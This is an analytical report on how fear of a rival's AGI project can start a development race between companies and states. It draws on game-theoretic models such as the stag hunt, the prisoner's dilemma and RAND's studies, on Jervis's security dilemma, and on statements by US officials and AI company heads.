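# How fear of a rival's AGI project speeds up AI development, and when the fear is justified

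## How fear of a rival can start a race

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Several large companies explicitly aim to build it. Some researchers expect superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at almost everything, to follow soon after. Developers watch their rivals closely because the first to succeed might gain a great deal, and because a badly made system might do great harm.

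In this report, a race is a contest in which each developer goes faster, or takes less care, because of what it expects a rival to do. Restraint means going slower, or taking more care, than a developer would if it were trying to finish first. Other writers use "race" more loosely. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) applies the word to several different contests, and its editors did not ask for a common definition. The narrow sense is useful because it identifies a cause of the developers' behavior. Two companies that work fast because customers pay for new products are competing, but they are racing only if one of them would work differently if it expected the other to act differently.

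### From a worry to a race

Suppose that two developers, A and B, each plan to test an AGI system for a year before releasing it. A comes to expect that B will finish first and release a poorly tested system. A would rather release the first AGI itself, so it cuts its testing to six months. B sees that A has halved its testing and is moving sooner than announced, but doesn't know why. A reckless competitor would look the same to B. B now has the same motive to hurry that A had, and better evidence that its rival is careless, because it has seen A cut its tests. B cuts its own testing to three months, and A takes this as confirmation of its original fear.

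Fear of a rival can start a race even if neither developer is greedy or hostile. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, describes a positive feedback loop in which each decision to speed up presses the others to follow. In the study's model, each country chooses between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one, which means working faster and giving less priority to reducing risk.

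Safety work is an obvious thing for a developer to cut when it fears a rival. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) says that this work involves curating data, testing, researching social effects, and being willing to delay a release or abandon a project. All of this takes time and money that a less careful developer could spend on reaching AGI sooner.

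The loop also depends on a prize for coming first, which Askell and colleagues acknowledge may be small. A pioneer can lock in customers and buy up scarce hardware, data and talent, but latecomers can copy its research and learn from its mistakes, and in many industries they have done better. The case for a large prize in AGI rests on a stronger claim about what the technology would do. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, assumes that the winner gains lasting military, political and economic dominance and that whoever comes second gets almost nothing. A would gain very little by waiting if this assumption holds, but would have much less reason to fear coming second if it doesn't.

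A's reasoning requires three beliefs about B: that B could build AGI soon, that B is trying to, and that B would do it without adequate precautions. Public argument tends to treat these as one belief. If B were capable and determined but careful, it would threaten A's profits and perhaps its influence, but A could hardly justify dropping its own tests in the name of safety. A would have plenty of time if B were careless but ten years behind.

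### The trust dilemma and the prisoner's dilemma

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show how much fear it takes to start a race. In the game below, two developers choose at the same time whether to hold back or race. Each number is what an outcome is worth to the developer making the choice, and both developers face the same table.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
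|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Each side does best if both hold back, because both can take their time and neither falls behind. A side that races alone wins, but with a hastily built system. If both race, each has some chance of winning and both face the added danger. The worst outcome for a side is to hold back while its rival races.

These payoffs create a trust dilemma, a game in which each side does best to hold back if the other does too, and to race if the other races. Game theorists also call it an assurance game or a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together or desert one another to chase a rabbit. The political scientist Robert Jervis pointed out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that even a hunter who prefers stag may leave his post because he suspects that a companion has misunderstood the plan, cannot resist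 a rabbit, or doubts another member of the party. Voicing this suspicion makes the problem worse because it gives the others a reason to doubt him.

Let p be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will hold back. The average payoffs to A are:

- holding back: 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p
- racing: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Holding back is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ 2 + p, or p ≥ 2/3. So even a developer that prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome will race if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is less than two in three.

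Now suppose that A and B would both hold back if they were sure of each other, but each thinks there is only a 50% chance that the other will. Holding back is then worth 2 on average and racing 2.5, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by holding back. Although each misjudged what the other wanted, each was right that the other might race. Learning B's true preferences would not be enough to make A hold back, because A must also believe that B trusts A. If A discovers that B puts the chance at 50%, A can work out that B will race, and A then has no reason to hold back.

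If only the reward for racing alone changes, from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 3p, which exceeds the 4p from holding back by 2 − p. Even when A is certain that B will hold back (p = 1), racing is worth 1 more, so no amount of trust makes restraint the better choice. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing.

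According to Jervis, players in a stag hunt desert only for defensive reasons, while those in a prisoner's dilemma also have an offensive reason, because they can gain by exploiting a partner who cooperates. Reassurance can end a purely defensive race. Ending a race that also has offensive motives requires changing the payoffs, for instance by penalizing racing or agreeing to share the prize. Repetition can help too, because players who expect to keep meeting indefinitely have a reason not to cheat now. It is an open question whether there would be another round after AGI. Askell and colleagues thought that AI development might be a perpetual contest to stay ahead.

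Planners can also convince themselves to race by leaving out a possible outcome. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum described what would follow if Britain alone built one, if Russia alone did, and if both did. It recommended building without mentioning the possibility that neither country would.

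### How danger changes the game

Whether a developer is better off racing alone than if nobody raced depends largely on how dangerous a hurried AGI would be to that developer. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, uses a simple model to show this. The outcome in which nobody builds superintelligence counts as zero, W is the value of winning, D is the harm from a catastrophe, and q is the chance that the winner loses control of its system. Building alone is then worth (1 − q)W − qD. This falls below zero, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt, once q exceeds W/(W + D). For someone who considers catastrophe nine times as bad as victory is good, that threshold is a 10% risk.

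In that model, greater harm from losing to a rival raises the amount of trust the players need but doesn't change which game they are in. If the developer dreads the rival's victory more, so that the 0 in the table becomes −4, the game remains a trust dilemma but the threshold rises from 2/3 to 6/7.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a related result in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* for two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any time. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern that neither firm would gain by abandoning alone. When the risk is high, the only equilibrium is pacing, in which the leader stops to let safety research or its rival catch up. When the risk is intermediate, the same two firms with the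 same prospects could settle into either pattern, much as in the trust dilemma.

In Tan's model, by contrast, a larger shared catastrophe does not slow a race that is already under way. The rival will deploy its system regardless, so a developer faces the same possible catastrophe whether it races or waits, and the size of that catastrophe doesn't affect its choice. The two papers differ over what a pause accomplishes. Fudenberg and Koh assume that when the leading firm stops, the danger stops growing at least until the other firm catches up, while Tan assumes that stopping leaves the decision to the rival. Both assumptions are plausible, and choosing between them requires evidence about how actual rivals would behave.

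### What each mistaken belief does

Beliefs about a rival's intention, capability and care affect the table in different ways, so a mistake about each causes a different problem. Intention affects p, the chance that the rival will hold back. Capability and care both affect the 0, the payoff for holding back alone, because capability determines whether the rival would then win and care determines how bad that would be.

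The first factor is B's capability. If B is so far behind that it could not win even against an unhurried A, then A loses little by holding back alone, and 3 is a fairer payoff for that case than 0. Holding back then gives A a higher payoff whatever B does (4 rather than 3 if B holds back, 3 rather than 2 if B races), so A doesn't need to trust B. An A that overrates B will cut its tests anyway and take a risk for no benefit, while one that underrates B will hold back and lose a lead it thought was safe.

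Wrongly suspecting a rival of intending to race can prevent an agreement that both sides would have accepted, as happened to the pair who gave each other a 50% chance. If A instead trusts a rival that is determined to race, A ends up holding back alone.

If A misjudges how careful B is, it also misjudges what losing to B would mean. Suppose B would be as careful as A. Losing would then deny A the prize but not bring a catastrophe, so A's payoff might be 1.5 instead of 0. The threshold would drop from 2/3 to 1/3, and the two developers at 50% would both hold back. But if A wrongly thinks B is reckless, it races, and if it wins, the first AGI is the kind of hurried system A set out to prevent, built by A itself. If A wrongly thinks B is careful, it holds back and lets a reckless developer go ahead.

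Jervis thought fear of exploitation, the 0 in the table, was the main cause of arms competition between states. His example is the American debate over whether to start a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of the programme believed the United States had enough of a margin to survive even if the Soviet Union took the lead. An advocate replied that if the Russians got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". The two sides could have agreed on every fact about the Soviet programme and still disagreed about whether to hurry.

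Many formal models leave such errors out. Abraham and colleagues, for example, assume that both countries have the same information and the same view of the benefits and risks. This keeps the mathematics simple, but their model cannot produce a race that begins with one side misjudging the other.

### Real, imagined and self-fulfilling races

A race is real if the rival would press on even if the developer held back. It is imagined if the rival is not trying to win, or is far less able to win than the developer believes. A self-fulfilling race begins with a false belief about a rival and becomes real when the rival reacts. The three can look alike from outside, because in each a developer may move fast and cite a rival as the reason. Telling them apart requires judging what the rival would have done if the developer had held back, which nobody can observe directly.

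A mistaken belief that a rival is racing can start a real race. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) say China is not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but warn that it may feel compelled to try if the idea that there is a race becomes widely accepted. Askell and colleagues made a similar point about companies. They analysed firms as if profit were their only motive, but cautioned that treating companies this way can help to make it true.

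States also face what Jervis called the security dilemma, in which the steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy threatened every country with a coast. Similarly, a government that wants the most advanced AI only so that nobody can coerce it would also gain the means to coerce others. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), once a state fields or demonstrates a new capability, its rivals feel pressure to match it, and the resulting cycle can make each side more convinced that the other is a threat. A well-meaning state can start this cycle as easily as an aggressive one.

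### Who is racing, and what is in dispute

As of December 2026, the leading American developers are Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI also competing. The main Chinese developers include Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. President Donald Trump has announced that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but his administration has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that it is not consistently racing. The Chinese government's aims are disputed. An American company may thus fear its domestic competitors, a Chinese company or the Chinese state, and its fear could be justified for only some of them.

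There are roughly three views of the race. The first is that it is unavoidable, because rivals will build AGI whatever one side does, and holding back only lets them win. The second is that the race rests on mutual distrust, and each side would stop if it could be sure the other would too. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) defends this view for superintelligence. The third is that the race is largely a story told by American companies and officials, some of whom benefit from it.

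Much of this disagreement is about facts, such as whether China is trying to reach AGI first and is able to, and whether American companies hurry because they fear one another or because speed benefits them anyway. In September 2026, the heads of several American companies proposed slowing down, but people disagree about whether rivals would do the same if one side slowed, and whether anyone could check. The size of the danger also matters, because a developer that thinks a hurried AGI would probably turn out fine has a reason to race even against a rival it trusts completely.

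## The view that rivals will build AGI whatever one side does

People who call the race unavoidable expect the first developer of AGI to gain a large and perhaps permanent advantage, so they think a side that holds back would give that advantage to its rival. If they are right, fear of a rival does little harm, because the rival would have kept developing AGI anyway.

Senior American officials have made this argument about China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Economic Club of New York in June 2026 that the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). He ranked this above worries about safety and unemployment, according to Guancha's *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国* (2026).

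In September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a compulsory halt. "We cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI," he told reporters, because the United States would then lose its edge to China (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). Two days earlier he had warned that "China will overlap us" if the government began to regulate (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026). He did not say how large the edge was or how long a moratorium would take to erase it.

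Neither official objected to companies slowing down voluntarily. Johnson said that they should if they wanted to, and he favored independent auditors. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle 2026) describes an interview in which Bessent said of the AI companies, "They can slow down any time they want to." This is hard to reconcile with the warning about China, because if all the leading American companies stopped voluntarily, the country would lose as much ground as it would under a moratorium of the same length. The two positions are consistent only if the officials expect few companies to stop, since a company that stopped alone would mostly lose ground to its American competitors.

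### RAND's model of the race

Abraham and colleagues model the argument mathematically in their RAND study. Two countries each choose once between a baseline and an accelerated pace, without knowing the other's choice. Exactly one of them will build AGI and receive a payoff A. The other receives B, the benefit of adopting AGI after its rival has built it. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of building it. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls below one half, to x. If at least one accelerates, both lose c, which covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

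The table below gives one country's average payoff in each case. The last column is an invented example in which A is 100, B is 20, x is 0.2 and c is 10.

| This country's pace | Rival's pace | Average payoff | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | 60 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 26 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 74 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 50 |

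If the rival keeps to the baseline pace, accelerating raises the country's payoff from 60 to 74. If the rival accelerates, doing the same raises it from 26 to 50. Both countries therefore accelerate and receive 50 each, although they would have received 60 each at the baseline pace. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is what a country gains on average from its better chance of coming first. In the example, it is 0.3 × 80 = 24, well above the cost of 10.

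If c is 30, accelerating alone yields only 54, less than the 60 from mutual restraint, so the game becomes a trust dilemma. A country that expects its rival to accelerate still does better by accelerating too, with 30 instead of 6, because it will lose 30 whatever it does. Restraint is the better choice only if the country thinks there is at least an 80% chance (24/30) that its rival will also hold back.

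The model also leaves out the possibility that nobody builds AGI. The baseline pace is slower and more careful, but it still leads to AGI, and each country still has a 50% chance of losing. Fear of the rival winning therefore matters more than in a game where both sides can stop. Abraham and colleagues assume that B is positive, but a country that expected the winner to dominate it might put B at −20. The gain from accelerating would then be 0.3 × 120 = 36, which exceeds even a cost of 30, so the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma again. Someone who thinks AGI is inevitable and losing would be terrible has a coherent reason to race, even if they believe racing is very dangerous.

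### What changes if countries can reconsider

Governments can change their pace of AI development over time, but repetition sustains restraint in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma only if nobody knows which round will be the last. If players know, they will race in the last round because no later round remains in which to punish them. Threatening to race in the last round therefore can't deter racing in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

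AGI complicates this because its arrival ends the game. Abraham and colleagues therefore give it a fixed chance of arriving in each round, and let countries earn returns from lesser AI until it does. In one version, each country commits to a single pace throughout. Restraint then survives only if a country earns enough more in the meantime by holding back than by accelerating alone to offset the better chance of winning that accelerating brings. With the payoffs in the table, the difference would have to be about 1.6 per round if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, and 14 if the chance is 50%. A slower developer seems unlikely to earn more from its products, so this version gives little hope of restraint.

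In another version, both countries start at the baseline pace, and both switch to acceleration for good if either one accelerates. Suppose that interim returns are the same at either pace and that AGI again has a 10% chance of arriving in each round. A country that accelerates first has a 10% chance of getting 74 before its rival responds and a 90% chance of ending up in a mutual race worth 50. Its average is 52.4, compared with 60 from continued restraint. If the chance of AGI per round were 50%, the average would be 62, and accelerating first would be the better choice. The two choices are equal at a chance of about 42%. The same payoffs that make racing the best choice in a single round can therefore favor restraint when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon.

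A round in this model is effectively the time a country takes to notice that its rival has accelerated and respond. Faster detection shortens the round and lowers the chance that AGI arrives within it, which makes cheating less attractive. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress that punishment works only if countries can detect violations.

People who think a race is unavoidable can reply that the chance of AGI will rise as the technology improves. The study holds this chance constant and lists that as a limitation. If both countries can foresee a round in which the chance will pass 42%, they know that they will race from then on. The threat of a future race then can't deter either country from racing in the round before, because the future race will happen anyway. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so neither country holds back now. Restraint can last only if the countries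 are really uncertain about when AGI will arrive.

### Sabotage

A country that fears a rival's project can also attack it. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), models the United States and China in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the game ends in mutual sabotage. Root then adds powerful new weapons that an AGI breakthrough might produce, the option of striking first, and repeated rounds. Each makes the rivalry less stable, even repetition, which can sustain restraint in Abraham and colleagues' model. Conditions for cooperation appear only once Root adds shared risks that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems and misalignment (AI pursuing goals that its makers did not intend).

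Some strategists hope that the threat of sabotage could prevent a race. Under a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, states would deter any rival from seeking AI dominance by threatening responses that range from covert disruption of its training runs to physical attacks. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, rejects the idea, arguing that neither the United States nor China has a strong enough means of attack short of nuclear weapons. If so, a determined rival could carry on despite the threat, as people who believe a race is unavoidable expect. A government that hoped only for a few months' delay might still be tempted to use sabotage, but Root's result suggests that such attacks could leave both sides worse off.

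### The case for staying ahead

*Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is the best-known argument for an American lead in AGI. Aschenbrenner thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and expected AI systems to take over AI research soon afterwards, quickly producing superintelligence. He argued that even a modest lead at that point could be decisive in war, and that China could still win by stealing American models and research secrets and by building data centers and power plants faster. He wanted much tighter security at the American laboratories and expected the US government to run a national AGI project before the end of the decade.

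The date Aschenbrenner gave for AGI has not yet arrived, but some of his other expectations can be checked. The United States has no national project of the kind he foresaw, and Bessent insists that the companies must take responsibility for what they build. Chinese developers have stayed close to American ones. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*, cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. A gap in test scores does not convert neatly into months, and such comparisons leave out unreleased models. Even so, the American lead is less comfortable than Aschenbrenner wanted.

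His worry about leaks has held up better. In September 2026, Bessent told Congress that Chinese firms distill American closed models (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, so a firm can do it without stealing the original.

Amodei wants democracies to lead because he objects to authoritarian control of AGI, which is a more specific reason than national advantage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Evidence that a Chinese developer was taking great care would not answer this objection, because an authoritarian government could use a perfectly reliable AGI to control its own people and coerce other countries. For Amodei, the reliability might even make things worse. In the RAND model,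 his concern is that B would be very low however safely the rival behaved.

Amodei wants the leading AI developers to slow down and has proposed a plan for it, but he considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. His reasons are partly that authoritarian rivals exist and partly that he believes companies can build AI safely, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Qi reports that Amodei told CBS News the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down too.

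#### A lead as time for safety

Aschenbrenner also valued a lead as a safety measure, and this may be the strongest argument for seeking one. If a developer is a year ahead of every competitor when it reaches a dangerous stage, it can spend nine months on testing and still finish first. A developer only a month ahead would lose its lead by doing the same. Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of two years rather than two months could decide whether anyone solved the safety problems in time. A lead might also protect other people. Amodei expects well-built AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious ones.

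The value of a lead depends on how the developer gets it. A developer that skips six months of testing now to have six more months for testing later has only postponed the work. The delay could still be worthwhile, because researchers may learn more from a system close to AGI than from a weaker one, and may have better AI tools to help them. It would not be worthwhile if the early shortcuts left flaws that were hard to find later, or if competitors sped up in response and the lead never appeared. Amodei acknowledges part of this problem, writing that the leading company has more power to pull others toward good practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

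One side can gain a lead by slowing its rival, which doesn't require skipping any tests. Aschenbrenner calls for better security and Amodei supports limits on chip exports, both of which are meant to slow the rival. Anyone who wants a lead mainly for safety should prefer such measures to faster development at home, at least until the rival finds a way around them.

An argument for keeping a lead over China must also explain why American companies would be willing and able to use that lead to slow down for testing. The leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model stops when the risk is high because a disaster would destroy its own profits. A country's lead is harder to use. If the United States were a year ahead of China but three American companies were within weeks of one another, none of them could spend the year on testing without falling behind the other two. They would need an agreement among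 themselves or an order from the government, and Johnson and Bessent have both resisted imposing a slowdown.

### Where the case is weakest

#### The winner may not control what it builds

Racing makes the most sense if the winner can use its AGI as it intends. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which the United States and China both know the technology is unsafe but fear defeat more. The essay concludes that "the rational move is to ignore the risk", because both would suffer the catastrophe but only one would win the prize.

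This goes too far, because an AGI that escapes its builder's control gives the builder no prize. If we replace the fixed cost in the RAND example with a chance q that a hurried AGI escapes control and leaves both countries with nothing, a country that accelerates alone gets 84(1 − q) on average. That is less than the 60 it gets from mutual restraint if q is above about 29%.

The essay's conclusion is right only for a country that is sure its rival will race. Joining the race then yields 60(1 − q) and holding back yields 36(1 − q), so joining is better for any q below 100%. The possibility of losing control removes the temptation to race against a cautious rival but barely reduces the fear of a reckless one. Katzke and Futerman reject racing on broader grounds, because they think a race would also raise the risk of war and weaken liberal democracy.

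#### Coming first may not bring lasting dominance

The advantage of building AGI first may also be smaller or shorter-lived than the argument requires. A report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points out that a state would have to apply AGI before gaining wealth or power from it, and that this could sometimes prove unworkable (CNAS 2026). The systems would need to do valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. A country that built AGI second but put it to use faster might lose little.

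Distillation has a similar effect. If a follower can obtain much of the leader's capability by training on its outputs, B moves closer to A and there is less reason to hurry. Bessent's testimony about Chinese firms therefore weakens the case for racing, although he drew a different conclusion and asked for more American open-source models. People who believe in a decisive lead answer that this will change once AI can do AI research. The first country to automate that work could improve its systems faster than anyone could copy them, and could keep the best ones private so that rivals had no outputs to train on. A small lead in ordinary products would then not be a reliable sign of how large a lead in AGI would be.

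#### The rival's pace may depend on one's own

The claim that rivals will build AGI anyway can mean that they will get there eventually, or that they will keep the same pace whatever anyone else does. The first is much easier to believe, but an argument for hurrying depends on something close to the second. If a rival would take twenty years by itself and five when pushed, it will build AGI either way, but the decision to push it still matters because it brings that AGI fifteen years sooner.

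To the extent that Chinese firms learn from American models through distillation, a slowdown in the United States would slow China as well. An official who believes that China depends heavily on copying American models cannot consistently claim that an American pause would have no effect on China's progress. The effect might be temporary, however, because Chinese firms that had caught up would have to do their own research and might then take the lead.

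American officials also act as if they can influence China's choices. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the United States was willing to discuss shared risks in talks with China in September 2026. Johnson rejected an international regulator but expected Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping to "make commitments to one another", which would be useless if China could not change course.

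In his June speech, Bessent said that China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead, and that the United States therefore had to keep its lead. On this account, American strength keeps China's choice open, and an offer to slow down would remove China's reason to bargain. The timing of the talks fits his explanation, but it would fit equally well if China had agreed to talk because it was worried about the technology. The two explanations imply opposite answers about whether a US pause would lead China to pause too, so choosing between them requires evidence about China's aims.

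### The payoff that would have to change

In the RAND example, the prisoner's dilemma disappears when the payoff for accelerating alone falls from 74 to below the 60 from mutual restraint. There are several ways to bring this about while leaving the other numbers as they were:

- The shared cost c could rise above 24, either because the danger is greater or because both countries come to recognize it.
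- The gap between A and B could shrink from 80 to less than about 33, for example if the winner had made a credible promise to share the benefits.
- The slower country's chance of coming first, x, could rise above 37.5%, so that haste bought less of an advantage.
- An outside penalty of more than 14 could fall on any country that accelerated alone.

All of these make restraint worth choosing if the rival is restrained, but not if the rival races, because coming second is still worse than an even chance of coming first. Abraham and colleagues also find that, in every version of their game, a country that believes its rival will accelerate wants to accelerate too. This gives people who think the race is unavoidable their best reply, because they can accept that AGI is dangerous, that the prize is uncertain and that both countries would prefer restraint, and still refuse to hold back first.

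That reply fails only if a second racer makes the situation substantially worse. The RAND model rules this out by assuming that one accelerating country creates the whole danger, though the study says future work could change that assumption. If the second country's haste added more than 24 to each side's losses, it would do better to hold back even while its rival raced. This could happen if two hurried projects meant two chances of disaster, or if the leader cut its tests further because the other country was racing too. But defenders of racing expect a careful country that joins in to lower the danger by keeping a careless one from winning. Sarah Kreps goes further in a paper in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, arguing that faster AGI development could make relations between the powers more stable.

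How much a country loses by misjudging its rival also depends on how the rival reacts. When c is 30, a country that trusts a rival and finds it racing gets 6 when it could have had 30 by racing too, a loss of 24. A country that races against a rival that would have held back gets 54 instead of 60, a loss of only 6, provided the rival keeps to its slower pace after seeing the other speed up. If the rival races in reply, both countries get 30 instead of 60, so the unjustified fear leaves each of them 30 worse off.

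## The view that each side races only because it expects the other to

People who think mutual distrust drives the race accept that holding back alone could be disastrous. But they see the race as a trust dilemma, in which the rival hurries mostly because it expects the other side to. The idea comes from a much older debate about why peaceful states arm.

### How defensive steps come to look hostile

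Before the First World War, the British Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. He concluded that Germany ran no corresponding risk. But the Germans knew that in any quarrel Britain could seize their colonies and trade. Jervis calls the British position half correct. Germany did intend to use its navy against Britain, but the British overlooked how threatening their own fleet looked to Germany.

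According to Jervis, the security dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over attack, and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. If defence is easier, a state can protect itself without matching everything its rival buys. If the preparations look different, a peaceful state can show its intentions by what it buys. The dilemma is worst when attack is easier and nobody can tell the preparations apart, because a state that only wants safety must behave just like an aggressor.

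AI does badly on the second point because, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, its civilian and military uses are deeply integrated and often functionally identical. It is less clear whether AI favors attack. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who fear it could invent biological weapons or find the submarines that carry a rival's nuclear missiles. They also cite James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures would thwart attempts to disarm a nuclear power. Even if Fearon is right, a government that expects to lose its deterrent may act on that fear.

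A state's margin for error also matters. Jervis observes that a state that can survive being cheated can watch what its rival does and then respond. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait until an aggressor had made its intentions clear, because it was an island with stable politics. Austria had strong powers all around it, and waiting that long would have put it in grave danger. It therefore claimed a right to interfere in its neighbors' affairs, which alarmed them. A government that expects superintelligence to follow AGI within months will think that it, like Austria, cannot safely wait.

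### Can a spiral start between rational governments?

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) reports that Jervis blamed spirals partly on leaders who did not understand them. If both sides knew they were in a stag hunt, it is unclear why rational leaders would arm. The political scientist Andrew Kydd addressed this puzzle in 1997 with a model in which some states are greedy and want war while others only want security. No state can be sure which kind it faces or what its rivals believe about it.

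An invented example shows why this second uncertainty matters. B thinks there is a 10% chance that A is greedy, and knows that a greedy A would arm. B sees A arm. If B is sure that a peaceful A would have felt safe and not armed, it must conclude that A is greedy. If B is sure that a peaceful A would have been frightened enough to arm, its estimate stays at 10%. If B thinks a peaceful A had a 30% chance of being that frightened, its estimate rises to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3), or about 27%.

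Governments that think their good intentions are obvious, as Grey did, assume a peaceful rival would have nothing to fear from them, so they treat a rival's arming as proof of aggression. Two peaceful states can therefore become more afraid of each other even if neither reasons badly from what it knows.

Kydd also considered how a state's early decisions about arming can signal whether it is greedy. If a greedy state would certainly arm at once, a state that waits shows that it is not greedy. Waiting is weaker evidence if a greedy state could gain by holding back at first and arming later. Waiting is also a risky signal for an AI developer that thinks a short delay could make it lose the race.

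### A small chance of a determined rival

In Kydd's model, peaceful states have no reason to arm if greedy states are rare enough. Baliga and Sjöström show that this isn't guaranteed when states vary by degree instead of being either peaceful or greedy.

In their model, two states decide at the same time whether to acquire new weapons. Each knows how eager it is to arm but not how eager the other is. A very small fraction of possible states are committed to arming whatever the other does. Nearly all the rest would like it best if neither side armed, but would arm if they thought the other would. A state that is almost as eager as the committed ones will arm merely because it might be facing one of them. This makes arming more likely, so slightly less eager states arm too, and so on. Under some conditions the only equilibrium is for both sides to arm, however rare the committed states are.

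In this illustration, which uses invented numbers, 5% of possible rivals race whatever happens. The share that race at each step of reasoning is 0.05 plus 1.2 times the share at the previous step. The last column uses 0.5 instead of 1.2.

| Step | Share racing, multiplier 1.2 | Share racing, multiplier 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 11% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 18% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 27% | 9.4% |
| 6 | 50% | 9.8% |
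| 9 | 100% | 10% |

A multiplier of 1.2 means that each extra percentage point of expected racing leads another 1.2% of possible rivals to race, so fear grows until everyone does. With a multiplier of 0.5, each step adds half as much as the one before, and the share of rivals who race settles at 0.05/(1 − 0.5), or 10%. These steps happen in each side's reasoning about the other, so the whole cascade can happen before anyone has built anything.

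If 1% were committed racers instead of 5%, the final share racing in the last column would fall from 10% to 2%. With the higher multiplier, everyone would still end up racing, but after 17 steps instead of 9. Evidence that committed racers are rare is therefore not very reassuring when fear spreads easily.

The multiplier depends on how many developers are only slightly less inclined to race than those already racing. With the payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0 used earlier for the trust dilemma, a developer races only if it thinks the chance that its rival will race is more than one in three. If every uncommitted developer had those payoffs, a 5% risk would not persuade any of them to race, and the cascade would never start. The cascade needs some developers who would race at a 5% risk, others at 10%, and so on. Accordingly, Baliga and Sjöström find that universal arming is the sole equilibrium only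 if there is enough uncertainty about how much each side values the outcomes.

In this model, each side correctly believes that the other is very probably peaceful, and correctly predicts that it will arm anyway.

### When talk can help

Talking seems an obvious remedy, but every state wants its opponent to stay unarmed, so every state has a reason to say that it is peaceful. If they all say so, the words carry no information. Baliga and Sjöström nevertheless find an equilibrium in which talk works, and they explain it with three kinds of state:

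- A very tough state always arms.
- A normal state arms only if it is almost sure that its opponent will.
- A fairly tough state wants to do whatever its opponent does, so it has the most to gain from knowing what that will be.

The very tough and normal states send a friendly message, which makes the opponent less likely to arm. The fairly tough state sends a hostile one, which makes its opponent more likely to arm but leaves no doubt about what the opponent will do.

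A friendly message rules out the fairly tough states, whose nervousness helps fear to spread, but not the very tough states, which send it too. Two normal states that exchange friendly messages therefore face only a small, acceptable risk that the other is very tough. If committed states are rare enough, talk can reduce the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero. However, there is always another equilibrium, in which both sides ignore what they hear.

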